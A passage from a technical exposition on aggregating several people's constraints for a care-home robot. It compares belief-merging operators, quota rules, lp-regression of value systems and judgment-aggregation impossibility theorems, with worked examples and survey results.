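Ana, Ben and Chloe each reject both of the extra plans that the maximum rule permits. In plan 010, the robot films from the doorway and reports nothing. Ana objects to the camera, Ben wants the robot to come in, and Chloe wants a report. In plan 101, the possible compromise from the previous section, the robot enters and reports with the camera off.

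Distance rules permit such plans because they treat a near miss as nearly acceptable. That is often reasonable for preferences. In the block of flats from the previous section, building everything gives a total distance of 5 and building only the tennis court gives 6. But the first plan differs from what one owner wants on all four features, while the second differs from what any owner wants on at most two. An owner can reasonably think of two wrong features as half as bad as four. A ban is different because if Ana forbids filming, a robot that films has broken her limit, however well it behaves otherwise.

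Konieczny and Pino Pérez think that excluding plans nobody accepts is easier to justify when merging beliefs than when merging goals. For constraints, exclusion is the better default, as argued in the previous section. An exception seems reasonable only if the people would rather give up one limit than live with somebody else's plan, the features don't interact harmfully, and each person gets something in return.

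Plan 101 might pass, since it gives each person something, but plan 010 fails. Ben and Chloe don't mind whether the robot films, so the only difference between 010 and 000 that matters to anyone is that 010 breaks Ana's limit. Yet if a locked door keeps the robot outside, the maximum rule permits both 010 and 000, and a robot that earns a point for filming will choose 010. GMax avoids this particular mistake.

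The two plans have identical GMax lists, (1, 1, 1), but the objections behind them differ. In 010, each person objects to a different feature. In 101, Ana and Chloe both object to the entry. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe operators that record which features each person objects to instead of how many. In their example, all four people object to the same single feature of one plan. Changing that feature would produce a plan that everyone accepts, so only the integrity constraint rules that plan out. The distances alone would not show this pattern, and a designer who sees it should check whether the integrity constraint is really necessary.

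### Counting the same thing twice

The designer could instead have described filming with two features, one for whether the camera is on and one for whether the robot stores the footage. If the robot always stores what it films, every disagreement about filming would then count as 2, even though the robot and the people are the same as before. Plan 010 would be 2 away from Ana's set, so the maximum rule would drop it and return {000, 101}.

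IC3 does not prevent this. The principle behind it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls irrelevance of syntax, covers how people word their formulas but not how the designer chooses the features.

Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, raise the same objection in judgment aggregation. Suppose two people both accept *p*. One also accepts *q*, and therefore "*p* and *q*", while the other rejects both. Their Hamming distance is 2. But since they agree on *p*, their disagreement about "*p* and *q*" follows from their disagreement about *q*, so the Hamming distance counts one disagreement twice. *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets* likewise treats Hamming distance as adequate only when the items are logically independent.

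Duddy and Piggins propose axioms that only one distance satisfies, and Hamming distance violates just one of them. Under their distance, two people's disagreements count as one if, given the points on which they agree, settling any one disagreement settles the rest. Two consistent sets of judgments are neighbours if no other consistent set contains everything they have in common, and the distance between any two sets is the smallest number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. In the example, the two people's judgments are neighbours, so they are 1 apart. In the care home, 000 and 010 are also neighbours, however many features describe the filming, and the maximum rule's result again includes 010.

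This works well for redundant descriptions, but it can undercount harms. If the robot's camera turns on whenever the robot enters the room and never otherwise, Duddy and Piggins's distance counts a disagreement about both entering and filming as one disagreement. For beliefs that would be correct, because knowing one fact tells us the other. But entering and filming are still two intrusions, even if they always happen together.

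### What one unit of distance is worth

Hamming distance gives every feature the same weight. A feature that nobody restricts, such as the chime, has no effect, because each person's set contains a plan that matches on it. But if Chloe insisted on the chime, leaving it out would count against a plan as much as filming does for Ana.

In the basic care-home case, the weights don't change the results of two of the rules. For any positive weights on the three features, the sum rule returns {000, 001} and GMax returns {000}. The weights do matter if the home requires the robot to check on the resident, either by entering or by filming from the doorway. With equal weights, the sum rule then returns 010, 011, 100 and 101, each with a total of 3. If filming counts even slightly more than entering, only 100 and 101 remain and the robot enters, whereas if entering counts more, only 010 and 011 remain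 and it films.

So the designer needs a reason for the weights, and the inference method does not provide one. The gains calculated earlier for Ana's bans measure how strongly the recordings support each ban, not how much she would mind if the robot broke it. Asking her is better, though someone with a firm limit may refuse to say how many missed reports would be as bad as one recording.

Weights also have to mean the same thing for different people. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call this the commensurability assumption. They find it sensible for several identical sensors but unrealistic for many groups of reasoning agents, and they note that voting theorists have criticised it heavily. Using equal weights still assumes that a feature matters as much to Ana as to Ben. Some operators do without the assumption, but their conclusions are much more cautious.

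The choice of distance can matter more than the weights. Marchant and Sarkar (2025), in *Axiomatic characterizations of dissimilarity orderings and distances between sets*, identify axioms that characterize the orderings produced by several distances, including the Hamming and Jaccard distances. The Jaccard distance treats a plan as the set of actions the robot takes. It divides the number of actions on which two plans differ by the number that appear in at least one of them. The distance from 000 to 100 is therefore 1, but the distance from 100 to 110 is only ½, because those two plans share an action.

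With the Jaccard distance, the sum rule returns only 001, while the maximum rule and GMax both return only 101. GMax's result changes from a robot that does nothing to one that enters and reports, a behavior all three people reject. GMax satisfies the nine postulates with either distance, so the postulates don't determine which distance to use. The designer has to decide whether a second intrusion is less serious than the first.

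Someone who cannot defend any such scale can instead set the distance to 0 for identical plans and 1 for all others. The sum rule and GMax then always give the same result, and a plan's score is the number of people who reject it.

### From yes/no features to numbers

Some limits are a matter of degree, such as how fast a robot may move or how close it may come to the bed. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, developed a way to merge numerical judgments. They apply it to *value systems*, which record how much a person or country prioritises each value and how far each action promotes or harms it. If *Rᵢ*[*j*] is person *i*'s number for item *j* and *wᵢ* is that person's weight, the method chooses the group's numbers *S*[*j*] to minimise

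(Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢ* |*Rᵢ*[*j*] − *S*[*j*]|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Statisticians call this ℓp-regression. Raising the parameter *p* makes large gaps count more relative to small ones. At *p* = 1, the method minimises the total gap, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call the utilitarian solution. At *p* = ∞, it minimises the largest gap, which they call the egalitarian solution.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, give an example in which four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car from 1 to 7. Their ratings are 7, 3, 3 and 1. With equal weights, the method gives these answers:

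| *p* | Group's rating | Total gap | Total squared gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (the median) | **6** | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 (the mean) | 7 | **19** | 3.5 |
| ∞ | 4 (halfway between the extremes) | 8 | 20 | **3** |

The friend who gave a 7 affects the median only by being above it, affects the mean somewhat, and affects the midpoint as much as everyone else combined.

The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" depend on how people's dissatisfaction grows with the gap between their own rating and the merged one. The median minimises total dissatisfaction if a gap of 4 is twice as bad as a gap of 2, while the mean minimises it if a gap of 4 is four times as bad. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use squared gaps and give more weight to ratings from people who care more about the value being rated. If all four friends had to agree on one rating, this weighting would lower it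 from 3.5 to about 3.05, mainly because one of the friends who chose 3 cares most about safety.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez mention operators that raise each person's distance to a power before adding, which also works for yes/no plans. Squaring the distances in the care-home table is enough to make 000 the only winner, as under GMax.

### What the method found in two surveys

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices. The researchers used the answers of 795 people to estimate how each person ranked five values, with 1 as the highest rank.

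| Value | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = 10 | *p* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian result puts all five values in the middle position. It minimises the largest gap but gives the municipality no guidance.

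The researchers also merged yes/no judgments about which values were relevant to which policies, which is the part of the study closest to merging permissions. At *p* = 2, each entry is the share of people who said yes. The highest was 45.2%, for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge. Since none reached a majority, every entry became 0 at *p* = 1. At *p* = ∞, every entry became 0.5, because each had at least one yes and one no. Applied to permissions, this egalitarian setting would return "half permitted" for anything on which even one person disagreed with the rest.

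The other test used survey data from 34 countries in the European Values Study. For each country, the researchers used the share of people who consider religion important as its degree of preference for religiosity over what they call permissiveness. A merged value above 0.5 favours religiosity.

| *p* | Equal weight per country | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
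| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the preferred value changes between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. The merged judgment of religious citizens on same-sex couples as parents changes sign at a lower *p*, from barely positive at *p* = 1 (0.007) to negative at *p* = 2 (−0.128).

At *p* = ∞ the weights have no effect, and the result depends only on the two most extreme countries. It is 0.58, halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and Czechia at 0.22. The other 32 countries could have any values in that range without changing the result.

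The figure of 0.504 for *p* = 1 is also less informative than it looks, because Europe is tied at this setting rather than slightly in favour of religiosity. In the country data that Lera-Leri and colleagues published in 2022, 17 countries are below 0.5 and 17 are above, so any value between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 minimises the total gap equally well.

To help decision-makers choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a transition point, where the result is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. It was about 3 for the Dutch survey and between 2 and 3 for the European one, so the same *p* can give a result closer to the utilitarian one on one dataset and closer to the egalitarian one on another. They recommend plotting these distances before choosing. This informs the choice, but when the preferred value changes between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3, anyone who has seen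 the results can pick *p* to get the answer they want. It would be safer to agree on *p* before seeing the results and report whether nearby values of *p* change the outcome.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues later measured how well the results suited individuals, using 876 participants from the Dutch survey. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and lower numbers are worse. For the judgments about policies, the egalitarian result gave everyone a score between −12.33 and −8, so it avoided the worst scores but suited nobody well. The utilitarian result had the widest spread, including some very low scores. As an alternative, they propose letting people form several groups with separate agreements, which is an option when a single merged result serves people badly.

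### Limits that work in only one direction

ℓp-regression treats a number that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad. That makes sense for ratings but not for most numerical limits. Suppose 7, 3, 3 and 1 were the highest speeds, in kilometres per hour, that four carers would accept from a robot near the bed. The method's answers of 3, 3.5 and 4 would all break the strictest carer's limit, and no value of *p* gives 1, although a robot moving at 1 km/h would satisfy everybody.

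The designer can avoid this by turning each limit into a set of acceptable speeds before merging. The strictest carer's set contains every speed up to 1 km/h, and the distance from a faster speed to that set is how far that speed exceeds the limit. Speeds up to 1 km/h are at distance 0 from all four sets, so the sum, maximum and GMax rules all return exactly those speeds. If the robot cannot do its job that slowly, the designer can set a minimum speed as an integrity constraint. With a minimum of 2 km/h, all three rules return 2 km/h, which breaks only the strictest carer's limit, and by as little as possible.

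## Merging by counting the people satisfied

A plan that narrowly breaks someone's limit still breaks it, so a designer may prefer to ignore distance and count only the people who fully accept the plan. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere and colleagues developed two families of rules based on this count.

### Fixed quotas

A *quota operator* keeps the plans that enough people accept. If *s*(*x*) is the number of people whose acceptable sets contain plan *x*, a quota of *k* gives

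Δᵏ(*E*, μ) = ⋂*E* ∩ μ, if this set contains any plans, and otherwise the plans in μ with *s*(*x*) ≥ *k*.

A quota can be absolute, meaning a number of people, or relative, meaning a share of the group. With a relative quota of 60%, a plan needs two acceptances in a group of three, since 60% of three is 1.8, which rounds up to two. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, a quota of one returns the five plans that at least one of them accepts, a quota of two returns only plan 001, and a quota of three returns no plans.

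Absolute quotas suit a group of fixed size. In a group that already disagrees, a newcomer can add plans to the result but never remove one, because adding a person can't reduce the number of people a plan satisfies. If a care home keeps a quota of two while its staff grows from three to thirty, almost any behaviour will satisfy at least two people, so the robot is allowed to do more as more people register limits. A relative quota avoids this problem.

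Everaere and colleagues prove that absolute quotas of at least one satisfy the disjunction postulate and all the IC postulates except IC1 and IC6. IC1 fails because the result can be empty. They considered returning everything the integrity constraint allows in that case, but this violates IC5 and the disjunction postulate. It would also permit a robot to carry out any of the eight plans when no plan meets the quota.

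A fixed quota can violate IC6 when groups combine. Suppose each of two shifts has two carers who want the robot inside and one who wants it outside. With a quota of two, each shift alone requires the robot to enter. Together, four people want it inside and two want it outside, so both options reach the quota and the robot may do either. A relative quota of two thirds would still require the robot to enter, though relative quotas violate IC6 on other profiles.

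Everaere and colleagues also state that every relative quota above zero satisfies the majority postulate, but the care home provides a counterexample. Merging only Ana's and Chloe's sets returns 001, the plan they share. If Ben joins them and the quota is one third, Ana's copies always make up at least a third of the group, however many times Ana's and Chloe's sets are repeated. That is enough to keep 000 in the result, so the result is never 001 alone. The postulate holds when the repeated group has no plan that all its members accept.

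The trouble comes from the rule's special treatment of unanimous plans, which it needs to satisfy IC2. This also removes much of the tolerance for error that a quota seems to offer. If 50 people all accept one plan, and 49 of them also accept twenty others, a quota of 45 returns only the unanimous plan. Gasparin and Ramdas's voting rule for uncertain sets, described earlier, would keep all 21. A designer who wants a quota mainly to protect against faulty inference would do better to drop the special case, which means giving up IC2.

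### The largest quota anyone can reach

The designer can also set *k* to the highest quota that any allowed plan reaches, instead of fixing it in advance. In the care home, the highest quota is two of three, and the result is 001. This rule ranks plans by number of supporters, as described earlier, so it satisfies all nine IC postulates. It also satisfies the majority and disjunction postulates.

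Its weakness is that the highest quota any plan can meet may be very low. Suppose the home rules out 001 because the staff will not act on a report unless the robot has entered or filmed. The best remaining plans, 000, 011, 100 and 110, have only one supporter each, so the rule returns all four. The robot earns 2 points for entering and 1 for filming, so it picks 110, which breaks both of Ana's limits and both of Chloe's.

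### Gmin

*Gmin* operators use distance to break such ties. They sort each plan's distances from smallest to largest and compare the lists at the first entry where they differ. The plan with the lower number there ranks higher. Each person who accepts a plan contributes a zero, so a plan with more supporters always ranks above one with fewer.

| Plan | People who accept it | Gmin list |
|---|---|---|
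| 000 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 001 | 2 | **(0, 0, 2)** |
| 010 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 011 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 100 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 101 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 110 | 1 | (0, 2, 2) |
| 111 | 0 | (1, 1, 2) |

Gmin returns 001, while GMax returned 000. GMax starts with the person furthest from satisfied, so Ben's distance of 2 rules out 001. Gmin starts with the people who are satisfied and reaches Ben last. (Some researchers call this order leximin, a name that economists use for the opposite priority, which starts with whoever is worst off.)

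The rules diverge further when circumstances change:

| Situation | Largest quota | Gmin | Sum | GMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No integrity constraint | 001 | 001 | 000, 001 | 000 |
| No report without entering or filming | 000, 011, 100, 110 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| Robot must enter | 100, 110 | 100 | 100, 101 | 101 |
| Robot must enter and report | 101, 111 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Two more carers like Ben | 100, 110 | 100 | 100 | 000 |

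When the robot has to enter, Gmin is the only one of the four that picks a plan somebody accepts and also keeps the camera off. Only Ben still has an acceptable plan, and he doesn't mind filming, so Gmin's choice depends on Ana's distances, which favour 100.

Gmin satisfies the nine IC postulates and the disjunction postulate for any distance, but not the majority postulate. If the robot must enter, adding a hundred more people like Chloe would not change the result from 100 to 101, even though 101 would at least give them their report. This is because none of them accepts any plan with entry, whereas Ben does. Anyone whose limits the integrity constraint has overridden therefore has no say except in a tie.

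### Why nobody gets a plan that everyone rejects

If the integrity constraint allows at least one plan that someone accepts, the largest reachable quota is at least one, so every plan that reaches it has at least one supporter. Gmin guarantees the same, because a plan's list starts with 0 if someone accepts it and with a higher number if everyone rejects it.

If the robot must enter and report, nobody accepts either remaining plan and the protection ends. The largest reachable quota falls to zero, which both plans meet, so the rule permits both. Gmin returns 101, the closer of the two. Only a fixed quota of at least one person returns no plan, which gives the robot a reason to call a nurse.

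### Maximal consistent subsets

An older approach uses the *maximal consistent subsets* mentioned earlier, which are groups of people who share an allowed plan but would share none if anyone else were added. The care home has two, {Ana, Chloe} and {Ben}. Accepting every plan shared within either subset gives {001, 100, 110}, and preferring the larger subset gives 001.

The result of the first version does not depend on how many people hold a view, so adding ten more carers like Ben would not change it. This version returns the same plans as Liberatore's method for sources of unknown reliability, and has the same drawback when the robot may carry out any of those plans.

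It also fails IC6 and IC8. Ruling out 001 shows the IC8 failure. Two plans from the original result, 100 and 110, are still available, so IC8 forbids adding any plans to it. But Ana and Chloe no longer share a plan, so each alone becomes a maximal subset, and 000 and 011 enter the result.

*DA2 merging operators* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, 2004) surveys such rules and includes a variant that finds the subsets first and applies the integrity constraint afterwards. This variant discards {Ana, Chloe} because their shared plan is unavailable and returns only Ben's two plans, even though Ana and Chloe each still have an acceptable plan. This is hard to defend for constraints, since it ignores two people because they agreed with each other.

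### How the formulas are split

The rule described so far treats each person's limits as a single formula, to be kept or dropped whole. Many versions instead pool everyone's separate formulas and look for maximal consistent subsets of the pool.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the difference, in which one source supplies *a* and *b* and another supplies ¬*b*. Suppose *a* means that the robot enters and *b* that it films. If the first source supplies *a* and *b* as separate formulas, the maximal consistent subsets are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, ¬*b*}, and the robot enters either way because nobody objected to that. If the first source instead supplies the single formula *a* ∧ *b*, which allows exactly the same plans, the subsets are {*a* ∧ *b*} and {¬*b*}, and the second lets the robot stay out.

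It makes sense to split a witness's testimony into separate statements. *Combining Knowledge Bases* describes two people near a shooting. John says that the murderer wore an orange coat and left in a car, which John did not see. Bill says that the coat was dark and the car was a pink Mercedes. The police can conclude that the car was a pink Mercedes if the statements are kept separate, because only the descriptions of the coat conflict. But if each witness's testimony is a single formula, they have to choose between whole stories, and the Mercedes is only a possibility.

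In the care home, the way someone writes down the limits can decide almost everything. These three versions describe the same acceptable sets:

| One formula for each | Plans from all maximal subsets | Plans from the largest, counting each person's copy |
|---|---|---|
| person | 001, 100, 110 | 001 |
| limit | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 000, 001 |
| forbidden plan | all eight | 001 |

With one formula per limit, Ana's objection to filming conflicts with nothing and is in every subset, so the robot never films. This improves on the first row, but the result now includes 101, which everyone rejects. Everaere and colleagues describe formula-based rules as typically satisfying the disjunction postulate, but this holds only if each person's limits are kept together.

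The last row is the most alarming because the robot may do anything. Everyone's limits are now bans on particular plans, and each of the eight plans is banned by at least one person. Lifting the bans on any one plan makes the rest consistent, so there are eight maximal subsets, each allowing a different plan. Scobee and Sastry's lists of forbidden state-action pairs have a similar form.

Preferring the largest subsets helps, but it counts formulas rather than people. In the middle row, this gives the sum rule's answer again, because each limit concerns one feature and the number of broken limits equals the Hamming distance. In an example from Konieczny and colleagues, three of four sources support *a*, yet the largest subsets of the pooled formulas all contain ¬*a*. Two of the formulas have the form "if *a*, then …" and contradict each other when *a* is true. Both hold automatically when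 *a* is false, so rejecting *a* lets the rule keep more formulas.

Konieczny and colleagues separate the two kinds of counting by aggregating twice, first over each person's formulas and then over people. Counting the people who have at least one broken limit gives the largest-quota rule, which returns 001. Counting every broken limit separately returns {000, 001}. They argue that the way a person's limits are split into formulas should matter because separate formulas are distinct reasons. Taking the split into account also lets a rule use a source that contradicts itself, by keeping the statements that are not part of the contradiction. This could help when an inference program learns incompatible limits for one person.

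The defence is persuasive if Ana wrote the list herself, because two separate entries would suggest that she wants the camera off even if the robot has to come in. But a learning algorithm that adds bans one at a time produces separate entries for everybody, so its list is not evidence of whether Ana would want one limit kept if the other were broken.

Keeping each person's limits as one formula is therefore the safer default, but it loses uncontested limits such as Ana's on filming. Limits can also be split more carefully. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a rule that keeps only the maximal subsets compatible with the most people. It returns 001 for all three rows of the table, but can still depend on the split in other cases. Liberatore considers giving all of a person's formulas the same unknown weight. With one formula per limit, this removes 101 and leaves 000, 001 and 100. If the result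 still changes with the split, the designer should ask people which of their limits they would keep when they can't keep them all.

### What a count leaves out

Counting satisfied people does not require a common scale of harm. Describing the camera with two features instead of one, or replacing the Hamming distance with the Jaccard distance, cannot change the result of a quota rule. Such choices affect Gmin only when plans tie on the number of supporters. This is a considerable advantage for limits learned from behaviour, because the recordings show little about how much a person would mind a breach. Quota rules are also harder to manipulate by misreporting than most distance rules, as discussed in a later section.

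However, some of the difficulty remains in the inference step, where a cut-off decides what each person accepts. As shown earlier for Ana and Chloe, a spurious ban on reporting in Ana's set can make a count more permissive. With Ben included, the largest-quota rule would return all five plans that at least one person accepts, and the robot would choose 110. A fixed quota of two would return no plans, and Gmin would return 000. With so few people, either of these is safer than using the largest quota that any plan can reach.

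A count also leaves out how badly the losing side fares. Plan 001 breaks both of Ben's limits. Plan 000 would break one of his and one of Chloe's, but any counting rule would still pick 001 because it has two supporters. The care home makes this choice every evening, so Ben would lose every time. In a group of 101 people, a plan that 51 accept and 50 find intolerable beats one that 50 accept and 51 find slightly annoying.

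The designer can limit this damage without building a full scale of harm by deciding in advance which breaches are too serious for any majority to impose. If the home adds an integrity constraint that no plan may break both of anyone's limits, only 000, 010 and 101 remain. Of these, only 000 has a supporter, so every rule in this section that ranks plans with more supporters higher returns it. Ben still does not get the visit he wants, but the robot no longer sends the report he objects to.

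## Voting on each constraint separately

The rules so far compare whole plans. An alternative that looks much easier is to vote on each permission separately, using the six questions described earlier, and adopt the majority's answer to each.

Among Ana, Ben and Chloe, two forbid entry, so the robot has to stay outside. Majorities allow everything else, including filming, which Ben and Chloe both permit. The robot may therefore carry out 000, 001, 010 or 011. Since filming earns a point, it will choose 010 or 011, even though nobody accepts 010. Ben voted to allow filming because he accepts plan 110, where the robot films inside the room, but his vote helped allow filming from the doorway, which he rejects.

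### A vote that forbids everything

Separate votes can also leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose it must check whether a resident has taken the tablets by entering the room, looking through a doorway camera or asking over the intercom. Three other carers, Eva, Farid and Grace, each permit a different one of these and forbid the other two, so a majority forbids every option.

| | Enter | Use the camera | Use the intercom |
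|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | permits | forbids | forbids |
| Farid | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Grace | forbids | forbids | permits |
| **Majority** | **forbids** | **forbids** | **forbids** |

Each carer left the robot a way to do its job, but the majority forbids all three.

### The court puzzle

Legal scholars found the same problem in courts. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) presents an example that Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract forbade some action and the defendant did it.

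| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict it. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two conditions and decides liability from those results, but wins if the court votes only on liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that this can happen to any group that votes on connected questions, and called it the *discursive dilemma*.

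The contradiction arises because the three majorities consist of different judges. Judges 1 and 2 support the first condition, 1 and 3 support the second, and 2 and 3 reject liability. No judge holds all three of the views that the court ends up with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the sum rule from belief merging to this case, with the law as the integrity constraint. Four sets of answers obey the law, with 1 standing for yes and 0 for no.

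| Court's answers | Distance from Judge 1 | Distance from Judge 2 | Distance from Judge 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's answers, 110, would have a lower total of 3, but they break the law, so the rule returns a three-way tie between the judges' own opinions. That avoids the contradiction, but the court still doesn't know whether the defendant is liable. The maximum, GMax and Gmin rules all give the same tie. For Eva, Farid and Grace, the sum rule also gives a tie, between permitting only entry, only the camera and only the intercom, and someone still has to break it.

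### Why a cleverer vote does not help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that replacing the majority with some other threshold cannot solve the problem in general. Their theorem concerns an *agenda*, which is the list of propositions that the group judges, together with their negations. The agenda must contain at least two basic propositions, *P* and *Q*, and also "*P* and *Q*". No voting rule for such an agenda meets all four of these conditions:

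- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of individual judgments, provided that each person's judgments are complete and consistent.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation) and consistent, and they include everything on the agenda that follows from them.
- *Anonymity*: swapping one person's judgments with another's makes no difference.
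- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The court case shows why these conditions clash when there are three people. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. "The contract forbade it", "the defendant did it" and "the defendant is not liable" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them contradicts the law. If the group rejects them, completeness forces it to accept their negations, which also contradicts the law because the defendant would be liable for something the contract didn't forbid.

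Systematicity is the easiest condition to give up. There is no obvious reason why a ban on filming should need exactly as many votes as a ban on using the intercom. But Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved a stronger theorem that does not require equal treatment of propositions. It keeps universal domain and collective rationality and replaces the other two conditions with these:

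- *Independence*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that same proposition. The standard may differ from one proposition to another.
- *Unanimity preservation*: if everyone submits the same set of judgments, the group adopts it.

On a sufficiently connected agenda, the only rules that satisfy all four conditions are *dictatorships*, which always copy the judgments of one fixed person.

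An agenda is "sufficiently connected" if it meets two conditions. First, it must be *path-connected*, which means that a chain of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use further propositions from the agenda as premises. Second, it must contain a *minimal inconsistent set*, a set of propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed, and this set must also become consistent when some even number of its members are negated. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, shows that the court's agenda meets both conditions if the judges also vote on the legal rule itself.

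The proof works with *winning groups*. A group wins on a proposition if the proposition passes when exactly that group accepts it. The chains of inference ensure that the same groups win on every proposition. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 form a winning group, Judges 1 and 3 form another, and everyone accepts the legal rule. Both conditions for liability then pass, so the court must find the defendant liable. Only Judge 1 accepts that the defendant is liable, so Judge 1 alone is a winning group. In the same way, the overlap of any two winning groups is also a winning group. The smallest winning group cannot contain more than one person, because if its members disagreed about a proposition, neither the proposition nor its negation would pass and the result would be incomplete. The smallest winning group is therefore a single person, who decides every proposition.

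This stronger theorem does not apply to the three ways of checking on the resident, because their agenda is not path-connected. Two bans imply that the robot may use the third method, but a permission implies nothing about the other methods, so no chain of inferences leads from a permission back to a ban. A workable quota is therefore possible, but only if bans and permissions need different numbers of votes.

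### When a majority vote is safe

*Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) gives a test the designer can apply before anyone votes. With an odd number of people, majority voting always gives a complete and consistent result if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. Any two majorities share at least one person, and that person's judgments are consistent, so two propositions that both pass cannot contradict each other. Three majorities may have nobody in common, as in the court.

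The six questions for Ana, Ben and Chloe pass this test. The answers can rule out every plan only by forbidding both an action and its omission, such as entering and staying outside, which is a set of two answers. The vote was therefore certain to leave at least one plan, but not necessarily one that anybody would accept.

Adding the requirement to check on the resident creates a minimal inconsistent set of three bans, so the agenda fails the test. Many robot tasks will fail it for the same reason. If there are five interchangeable ways to do a job, the five bans together form a minimal inconsistent set. On a six-by-six grid where a robot must get from the top row to the bottom, banning all six cells of a row in between blocks every route, but removing any one of those bans opens a route. A majority vote could ban the whole row even though every voter had left the robot a way through. Having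 more ways to do a task therefore doesn't prevent a majority vote from banning all of them.

### A quota for prohibitions

The designer can prevent a total ban by requiring more votes to forbid an action. Suppose there are *m* actions, *n* people who each permit at least one of them, and a quota of *q* votes to forbid an action. Each person forbids at most *m* − 1 actions, so the group casts at most *n*(*m* − 1) votes to forbid. Banning everything takes at least *mq* votes. A total ban is therefore impossible if

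*q* > *n*(*m* − 1)/*m*

If *q* is any lower, the vote can ban every action. This happens when each person permits exactly one action and the permissions are spread as evenly as possible, because each action then has at least *q* people against it.

| Actions | People | Votes needed to forbid an action | Permissions that keep an action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
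| 10 | 100 | 91 | 10 |

The last column shows why the formula works. If 100 people each permit at least one of ten actions, at least ten of them must permit the same action, so a rule that keeps every action permitted by at least ten people always keeps at least one action.

*Which worlds are possible?* (List 2006) states the same result for permissions instead of prohibitions. List treats a judgment as a set of possible worlds and notes that the theory applies equally well to worlds people consider permissible. The worlds can therefore be whole plans, as with the fixed quotas in the previous section. With three people and eight plans, only a quota of one acceptance guarantees that some plan survives. The quota of two that gave 001 for Ana, Ben and Chloe worked only because Ana and Chloe happened to share a plan.

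#### What the quota costs

As the number of actions grows, the quota approaches unanimity, reaching it once there are at least as many actions as people. With ten actions and 100 people, the robot may do something that 90 people forbid. The quota is meant to keep the robot able to do its job, but it leaves minorities, and even large majorities, unprotected.

The safe quota forbids an action only if Eva, Farid and Grace all vote against it. Two of them vote against each action, so a majority vote would forbid every action. The safe quota forbids none, and the robot picks whichever method earns the most reward.

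The designer might also ask for a rule that always forbids something, since each of these carers forbids two of the three actions. List proves that if there are three or more options, and each person and the group must permit at least one option but not all of them, only a dictatorship satisfies both independence and unanimity. For example, with nine people and three actions, the quota must be at least seven to rule out a total ban, but at most three to ensure that something is forbidden.

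The quota also depends on how finely the designer divides the actions. If the designer splits the three ways of checking on the resident into ten variants, such as different camera resolutions and times of entry, the quota for nine people rises from seven to nine. A single carer can then stop any variant from being forbidden, even though nobody's views have changed.

#### Different quotas for different actions

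The quotas don't have to be equal. Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that a quota rule always gives consistent results exactly when, for every minimal inconsistent set, the quotas of its members add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1), where *k* is the size of the set. With nine people, the quotas for the bans on the three ways of checking on the resident must add up to at least 19.

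The equal quotas of seven add up to 21, which is more than necessary. The designer could lower the quota for banning the camera to a simple majority of five and keep the other two at seven. A single objection could even be enough to ban the camera if banning entry and banning the intercom each required all nine votes. If all nine people forbade both of those, each of them would have to permit the camera, so nobody would object to it.

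Setting a separate quota for each constraint protects a minority better than lowering every quota together. The designer can set a low quota for forbidding the most serious intrusion and compensate with higher quotas for other constraints. But the designer then has to decide which intrusion is the most serious, and recorded behaviour gives little evidence about that.

### Ways around the theorems

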